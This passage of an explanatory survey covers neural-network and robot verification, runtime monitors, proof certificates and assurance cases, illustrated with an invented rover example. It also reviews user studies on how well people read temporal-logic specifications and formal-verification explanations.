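Bak and Tran's proof assumes that the intruder flies straight, so it doesn't cover an intruder that turns. Researchers also sometimes have to model a substitute for the real system. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proves the safety of two open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X, partly because some of the real systems were not public.

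An imperfect model can still be useful. Luckcuck cites a study in which a crude simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test. But a proof can fail to apply because of one wrong assumption, so engineers need to know when an assumption fails. A runtime monitor can check the assumptions while the system operates. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives such monitors from a verified model and proves that any run that passes the checks fits the model.

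An invented example for the rover shows how this works. Suppose engineers have proved that it always stops at least 0.3 metres from a drum. Their model assumes a top speed of 0.5 metres per second, a decision every 0.2 seconds, and brakes that reduce the speed by at least 0.5 metres per second every second. At top speed, the rover travels 0.1 metres before its next decision and then needs 0.25 metres to stop. It must therefore brake whenever a drum is less than 0.65 metres away. The monitor would do the following:

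1. At each decision, it records the distance, the speed and the command.
2. It checks the command. If the rover is at top speed, a drum is less than 0.65 metres ahead and the command is anything other than "brake", the software is not behaving like the verified model.
3. At the next decision, it checks the rover's response. After 0.2 seconds of braking from top speed, the speed should be at most 0.4 metres per second.
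4. If the speed is 0.46, the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, perhaps because the floor is wet. The monitor reports that the proof no longer applies.

This alarm is also a good explanation for an engineer, because it identifies the failed assumption and the reading that contradicts it. But the alarm may come too late to prevent a collision. With brakes that weak, the rover needs about 0.63 metres to stop, but it may have started braking only 0.55 metres from the drum. Engineers could allow a larger margin or have the rover test its brakes in an open area before each patrol.

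Engineers also need to plan in advance how the rover should respond to an alarm, and to verify that response. Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect weak brakes in a vehicle but can't determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, drive only in safer conditions or stop altogether.

### Is the verification tool correct?

Verifiers are large programs and sometimes give wrong answers. In the 2025 competition, the organisers recorded 62 results from the main set of benchmarks as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Of these, 55 came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and doesn't guarantee its "safe" verdicts. Another five came from NeuralSAT, which finished second overall. Many verifiers use floating-point arithmetic for speed, and its rounding errors can add up. *Reluplex* acknowledges that its safeguards against these errors do not guarantee correct results.

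An engineer can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), proving a mature verifier correct would be close to infeasible, so a claim that no counterexample exists needs a certificate.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, include a proof small enough to follow by hand. It concerns a network with two neurons and three inputs, x, y and z, each between 0 and 1. Neuron 1 calculates x − y and neuron 2 calculates 2y + z. Each neuron outputs its result if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network subtracts neuron 1's output from neuron 2's. The claim is that the final output is always greater than −2.

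1. The total 2y + z is never negative, so neuron 2 always outputs 2y + z.
2. If neuron 1 is active, it outputs x − y. The network's output is then 3y + z − x, which is at least −1.
3. If neuron 1 is inactive, it outputs 0. The network's output is then 2y + z, which is at least 0.

The certificate lists these cases and, for each one, the equations to combine to reach a contradiction. The checker only has to do the arithmetic and confirm that no case is missing. The verifier has to find the cases and the right combinations, which is harder.

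*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a proof certificate can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because the proof may need to consider each neuron as both active and inactive. A certificate for a large network could be far too long for anyone to read, so an engineer can use it as evidence but hardly as an explanation.

The checker also needs to be trustworthy. Marabou, an established verifier, has a built-in checker that itself uses floating-point arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). PICID instead writes its proofs in a standard format for an independent checker that uses exact arithmetic. More than 99% of the proofs passed. PICID gave one wrong answer in the tests, and the proof for that answer indicated which steps might have caused the error.

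The certificate doesn't cover PICID's preprocessing, which converts the network and the property into equations. If that conversion contains an error, the checker could confirm a valid proof about the wrong network. Kaulen and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require tools to produce proofs. For now, running two unrelated verifiers on the same query is a sensible extra precaution.

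### Is the deployed code the verified code?

Bak and Tran's proof for fast drones depends on the step that rounds the inputs, so it applies to the deployed aircraft only if engineers install that step. With the step installed, the system behaves like a large lookup table and usually performs slightly worse.

The same network can behave slightly differently on different computers because of rounding. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, they accepted more counterexamples, and the number of NeuralSAT results they counted as incorrect rose from 5 to 17. These differences matter only when a network is very close to violating a property, so an engineer can avoid the problem by proving a slightly stronger property than the system needs.

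Verifying the code itself removes one possible mismatch. AJPF does this for BDI agents by checking the program that makes the decisions. Other tools check ordinary code against conditions that programmers write alongside it, or generate code from a verified design. A compiler still has to translate the code for the robot's processor, so engineers should repeat some tests on the robot's computer. They can also store a cryptographic hash of the verified files, a short value that changes if anyone alters them. The robot can recompute the hash at startup and block movement if it differs from the stored one.

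### An assurance case for the rover

An assurance case brings this evidence together by dividing a claim about the real system into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. The following fragment continues the invented braking example, with the main claim that the rover never comes within 0.3 metres of a drum during a patrol of this store.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
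|---|---|---|
| 0.3 metres is far enough | Hazard analysis with site staff | A wider load on the rover |
| In the model, the rover always brakes in time | Proof, certificate and independent check | A change to the braking rule |
| The brakes are as strong as the model assumes | Tests on the store's floor, and monitor records from patrols | A wet floor or worn tyres |
| The rover detects every drum in time | Sensor tests with real drums in poor light | A dirty or misaligned sensor |
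| The rover runs the verified software | Hash check and tests on its own computer | An error introduced by the compiler |

The proof supports only the second row, but it covers every distance and speed in the model, which testing could not do. Testing supplies the physical facts that the proof assumes, and field data shows whether they still hold. The table also helps an engineer investigate a near miss. If the monitor recorded weak braking, the engineer can start with the third row and doesn't have to redo the proof.

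Field data alone would be weak evidence about rare events. If the rover completed 200 similar patrols without a braking alarm, an engineer could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of patrols would trigger one. Showing with the same confidence that a vehicle has less than one accident per million hours would take about three million hours without an accident. Leahy and colleagues warn that collecting so much data would mean using an unverified system for a long time.

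Aviation engineers are still working out what such arguments should contain for learned components. NASA (2024) identified the relevant evidence for machine-learnt parts of aircraft. In a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues developed an assurance approach using a system that helps aircraft line up with a runway.

An assurance case also needs maintenance. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) stresses that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context and cannot be settled once and for all. If the site replaces its steel drums with wider ones, the case may no longer be valid, even though the proof still is. Leahy and colleagues discuss "dynamic assurance cases", which contain information that can change after deployment. A rover with one might detect that weak brakes had invalidated part of its case and warn the operator.

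### If AI makes proofs cheaper

AI systems could greatly reduce the skilled work needed to write proofs about software. Certificates make it fairly safe to use AI-written proofs, because a small checker will reject a proof if any step is wrong.

However, the checker doesn't detect whether the model proved the right thing. Lean likewise accepted many statements with the wrong meaning in the translation experiment described earlier. Making proofs easier to produce could even worsen this problem if engineers accumulate hundreds of proved properties that nobody has reviewed.

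Faster provers could let engineers try several versions of a requirement and study the counterexamples to each. With the ACAS Xu property that was false for 35 networks, a faster prover would have found the counterexamples sooner, but people who understood collision avoidance would still have had to decide whether an unnecessary turn was acceptable.

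## Experiments with people: whether explanations help their readers

People have to decide whether a specification is right and, when a proof fails, understand the counterexample. Researchers have tested how well people do these tasks and whether explanations help. The results are mostly discouraging, though few of the experiments involved engineers doing their own work.

The experiments measure three things that are easy to confuse:

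- **Trust** is how willing someone is to rely on the system.
- **Understanding** is whether they know why it acted as it did. Many researchers only ask people whether they feel they understand.
- **Correct judgement** is whether they reach the right conclusion, such as noticing a fault or stepping in when they should.

Suppose the waste-store rover turns towards waypoint C because its software mistook a shadow for a crate, and the operator's screen shows "Obstacle on the way to B". The operator might trust the rover more and feel well informed, but send somebody to remove an obstacle that isn't there.

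### Few researchers test explanations on people

For *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined temporal logic with words such as "interpretable". They found 25 that claimed people could interpret the specifications. Three cited social science research in support, but none tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers from across explainable AI. They then picked out 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Of these, 128 reported a study with people, or 0.7% of all the papers collected.

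The true share is probably higher, because the search terms did not include the common phrase "user study". Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five included an evaluation with users. By either estimate, most claims that people can understand an explanation rest on the judgement of whoever designed it.

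### Checking rules written in temporal logic

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test, in which they paid 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, to check rules for a simple game of capture the flag. A blue robot on a grid has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red robots. The rules were in signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time limits to the temporal logic described earlier. For example, a rule could require the robot to reach a certain column within 20 steps.

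Each participant saw 30 cases, each with a starting position and a set of rules, and chose one of three answers:

- Every plan that follows the rules wins, so the rules are valid.
- No plan can follow the rules.
- Some plan follows the rules and still loses.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would have scored about 33%. But half of the cases were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

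Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right when the rules were valid and usually wrong when the rules allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped there. Suppose the rules require the robot to fetch the flag within 40 steps but don't mention a red robot beside the shortest route. Someone who imagines the robot taking a longer route might approve the rules, although they also allow the short route past the red robot.

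The experiment compared three formats: the raw formula, a translation into indented English, and a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. People may understand each rule in plain English and still miss what the rules allow together.

Participants familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher, but their scores varied a lot. They were also very confident, and no less so when their answers were wrong. Colleagues therefore can't use a specification reviewer's confidence to decide which approvals to check again.

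### How trained people misread formulas

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied people who had already learned temporal logic. The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to the logic.

Students on a university logic course and 29 researchers, 22 of whom worked in formal methods, took part in four rounds of surveys. Participants translated short formulas into English, translated English sentences into formulas, and judged whether a given run satisfied a formula. Most questions in the later rounds were about a panel with red, green and blue lights.

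| Task | Wrong answers, researchers | Wrong answers, students in the later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 15% | 23–24% |
| English into formula | 28% | 47% |

These rates probably overstate how often people make mistakes at work. Greenman and colleagues deliberately chose questions that had exposed misunderstandings in the first round, and participants could not test what a formula meant before submitting it. But the formulas were much shorter than many real specifications.

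The mistakes followed patterns, and several could affect the rover. Its requirement from earlier was:

always ( blocked → ( clear until atC ) )

| Mistaken belief | What the reader would think | What the formula means |
|---|---|---|
| "p until q" allows q never to happen | The rover may wait safely in the aisle forever | The rover must reach C |
| p has to stop when q happens | The rover must be too close to a drum when it reaches C | The rover may still be clear of the drums at C |
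| "Always" goes without saying | Leaving out "always" makes no difference | Without "always", the formula covers only an obstacle recorded at the first step |

Half of the students in one round, nine of the 11 in another, and two of the researchers showed the first of these beliefs when translating formulas into English. When people wrote formulas themselves, their most common mistake was leaving out "always". This is dangerous because a model checker would accept the weaker formula and might prove it.

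Other work suggests that a short course is not enough. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Vinter and others with computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language. When a specification mentioned familiar things, they often reasoned about the things themselves instead of what the specification stated. Short courses helped them read the notation but not interpret it correctly, and years of experience best predicted accuracy.

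Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the answers that Greenman's participants gave about individual runs. These participants did much better overall, but they chose between only two answers and considered one run at a time. They still had more trouble recognising that a run broke a formula than that it satisfied one, so the tendency to approve doesn't seem to be limited to beginners or to one game.

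### Attempts to help people check rules

Teachers often get better results when students work with material instead of just reading it. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried this with 55 people and a similar game. They divided most of the participants into three groups:

- A control group read the rules and answered "valid" or "invalid".
- A second group had to draw example runs before answering. To answer "valid", they had to draw three runs that followed the rules and won. To answer "invalid", they needed one that followed the rules and lost.
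- A third group did the same, but a runtime monitor rejected any run that broke the rules.

The control group got 62% right, the group that drew runs without feedback 66%, and the group with feedback 67%. These differences were not statistically significant, although drawing the runs roughly doubled the time people spent. With fewer than 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Guessing between two answers would score 50%, so the overall figure of 65% doesn't mean that these participants did better than those in the earlier experiment.

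One losing run that the rules allow proves that they are invalid, but three winning runs prove almost nothing, because the rules may allow thousands of other runs. When the rules were invalid, people who got the answer wrong were more likely to have drawn runs that followed the rules. They had probably found three winning runs and concluded that the rules allowed no losing ones.

One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software find them automatically. Model checkers can already find them when the goal is precise enough to write down. For unwritten goals, software could generate unusual runs that the rules allow, and a person could judge whether any of them is unacceptable. A nuclear inspector who saw a run in which the rover followed all its rules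 but parked in an aisle for six hours would notice the missing requirement much sooner than by reading formulas.

Siu and colleagues propose showing reviewers several specifications and asking which is right, since this doesn't invite a simple "yes". *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated tutor designed around known misunderstandings. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to explain which part of a requirement each part of a formula represents, and discusses drawing formulas as timelines. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program that learns a specification from answers to its queries, but a study with human users is still future work.

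These are reasonable ideas. However, translation into English also seemed reasonable before anyone tested it, and it made no clear difference to accuracy.

### Explained counterexamples at Bosch

A model checker's counterexample is a run that violates the specification, so the reader only has to work out what went wrong in it. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation at Bosch* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) tested a tool that explains counterexamples in restricted English.

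Thirteen Bosch engineers with some experience of formal methods took part. They began with an airbag system and the raw output of a model checker, a long formula and a list of variable values. The researchers had highlighted the inconsistent parts of the formula to make the comparison fairer. The engineers then moved on to a power steering system and an explained counterexample, which showed the two conflicting requirements, the component responsible, and the moment when a control channel was "Passive" although it should have been "Master".

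Most of the engineers felt that the explanation helped them understand better and faster than the raw output did. This is encouraging, particularly because the steering system was harder. Seven of the 13 found it difficult, while 11 had not found the airbag system difficult.

The evidence is still weak, because the comparison relied on the engineers' opinions rather than a count of the faults they correctly identified. Everyone also saw the raw output before the explanation, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Two of the researchers worked at Bosch during the study, so the engineers were judging their colleagues' tool.

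In a separate survey of 41 Bosch engineers, 23 thought that more understandable notation would definitely increase the use of formal methods. One engineer who disagreed argued that writing a formal model is the hard part, and that anyone who can do it can cope with the notation. Both views could be right, since the person who writes a specification is often not the person who has to approve it.

### Attribution tools and planted faults

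Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, came closer to measuring correct judgement. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, and a tool for explaining it. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each input that people can inspect on a graph.

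The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. The table lists each problem and the number of data scientists who noticed it. The researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing.

| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| The data is from 1994 and may be out of date | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages had been filled in as 38, mostly affecting the prediction for that age | 4 of 11 |
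| The data records education twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours are in arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Three different names refer to federal employees | 1 of 11 |

Participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems on average. The two that most people noticed were general cautions that an experienced data scientist might raise about any model. Participants noticed the other four in only 11 of 44 possible cases.

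The problem with ages is especially relevant to engineers. The researchers had entered 38 as the age of a tenth of the people with high incomes, so the model learned that being 38 was a strong sign of a high income. The graph accurately showed this as a spike at 38. Although the spike revealed the fault, one participant accepted it as a fact about the world: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

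Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw normal explanations, and the rest saw explanations with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People who saw the rearranged explanations were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it no less ready for use. Few people in either group wrote down any suspicions, and about two-thirds of all participants thought the model was ready. Those with more experience were less likely to be misled by the rearranged explanations.

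People using the additive model read its graphs more accurately than people using SHAP read theirs, and reported less mental effort. But everyone had a tool, so the study can't show whether people would have noticed more or fewer problems without one. The participants were also unfamiliar with the data, and an engineer who knew the waste store well might be quicker to question a strange pattern in the rover's readings.

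### Operators

An operator has less time than an engineer and may be watching several machines at once, so a useful experiment would measure performance and workload as well as trust. The studies above don't do this because none of their participants had to supervise a running system, but related work on people who receive advice from software gives some idea of what to expect.

More information can make decisions worse. Kaur and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, who found that people could more easily predict the output of a model with few inputs but were no more willing to follow its predictions. The study also found that showing people too much of a model's workings could overload them, so that they followed it even when it was wrong. This supports the rover designers' warning that extra detail could delay an operator at a critical moment, and suggests that it could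 also lead to a worse decision.

Operators' opinions may also be a poor guide to which display works best. Hurley and colleagues refer to studies by Buçinca and others in which people had to think about a problem before accepting an AI system's advice. These participants relied on the advice more appropriately but gave the system lower ratings. A company that chose the display its operators said they liked could easily reject a better one.

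For the rover, researchers could show operators some diversions caused by real crates and others caused by shadows. Half of the operators would see only the new destination, and the other half would also see the reason and a camera image. The researchers would then count how often each group intervened correctly, how long they took, and how much effort they reported. If the explanation raised trust equally for crates and shadows, it would make operators more comfortable without helping them decide when to intervene.

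### The public

Winikoff tested the explanations that BDI agents can generate from their goals, beliefs and preferences. Participants recruited online read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue. Some got a full explanation of each action, some a contrastive one, and some none. For example, when the robot mixed ingredients by hand, the contrastive explanation was that it did not have a mixer. The full explanation also listed its goals of making pancake mix and making pancakes.

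Of 161 responses, Winikoff analysed 104. Thirty people had failed at least one attention check, and another 27 had given inconsistent answers about trust. These are the median trust scores on a five-point scale:

| System | Contrastive | None | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3 or 3.17 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3 or 3.17 |

The paper is inconsistent about which of the two medians for full explanations belongs to which system. Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones in both cases, but neither kind produced significantly more than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who got a full explanation were less sure that the system had done the right thing than people who got none.

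The drone result is less convincing than the robot result. It only narrowly reached statistical significance, and the material seems to contain a mistake. In two of the three drone scenarios, the drone is delivering supplies, but the full explanation includes "I have a task to guide the first responder", which the contrastive versions leave out. Anyone who noticed the mismatch had a good reason to trust the full explanation less.

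Participants preferred the shorter, contrastive explanations in two scenarios and the full ones in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. In one scenario, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation is "I did this because I have a spatula." This is a sensible answer for someone who wondered why the robot didn't toss the pancake in the air, but a poor one for someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment, which was because the first side was ready. Winikoff therefore recommends letting people state the alternative they have in mind.

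An earlier survey also suggests that people do not always prefer the shortest explanation. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked people to imagine a phone assistant that unexpectedly buys them a bus ticket. Of five explanations, people most liked the one that gave the assistant's beliefs (no bicycle was available, but money was) and the preference behind its choice (the bus was quicker than walking). They liked it more than shorter versions that gave only the beliefs or only the preference, and more than a longer version that added the assistant's goals and its reason for buying the ticket.

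Winikoff's experiment measured trust and how well people felt they understood the systems, and felt understanding differed significantly in only one scenario. Because the systems behaved sensibly in every scenario, the experiment can't show whether contrastive explanations would help people distrust a system that was making a mistake, which is at least as important as whether they increase trust.

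Omeiza and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing judgement in a study of driverless cars. Winikoff reports that people who received contrastive explanations understood the car's behaviour no better than people who received ordinary "why" explanations, but were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. If this result holds up, contrastive explanations could be useful to an injured pedestrian or a court.

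### Which results apply to engineers

The results on misreading temporal logic probably apply best to the engineers and certifiers who review specifications. Most of the researchers who made these mistakes worked in formal methods, and many reviewers will have had less practice.

The 45% accuracy in the game does not apply directly to engineers. Most of those participants had no training, and an engineer would give the task to a model checker, since the rules for winning are precise. The tendency to approve is a more general concern, because it also appeared among trained people and with other notations. Engineers reviewing a specification should therefore spend most of their effort looking for unwanted behaviour that satisfies it.

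The findings about attribution tools apply fairly directly to engineers who debug learned components, because the participants did similar work. An engineer who sees an unexpected pattern in an attribution graph should change the data or the input and rerun the model before accepting an explanation for it.

The results on public trust apply least to engineers. An engineer's trust in the rover should fall if an explanation reveals a mistyped threshold, so a method that reliably raised trust would be a poor debugging tool. The advice to let people name the alternative they expected also applies to engineers, because they ask contrastive questions.

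Developers debugged faster with Whyline, the Java tool mentioned earlier, which may be the best evidence that explanations can help engineers. Researchers could test explained counterexamples in the same way. They could plant faults in two systems and give each engineer raw output for one and an explanation for the other, varying which system came with the explanation. They could then record how many faults the engineers correctly identified and how long it took.
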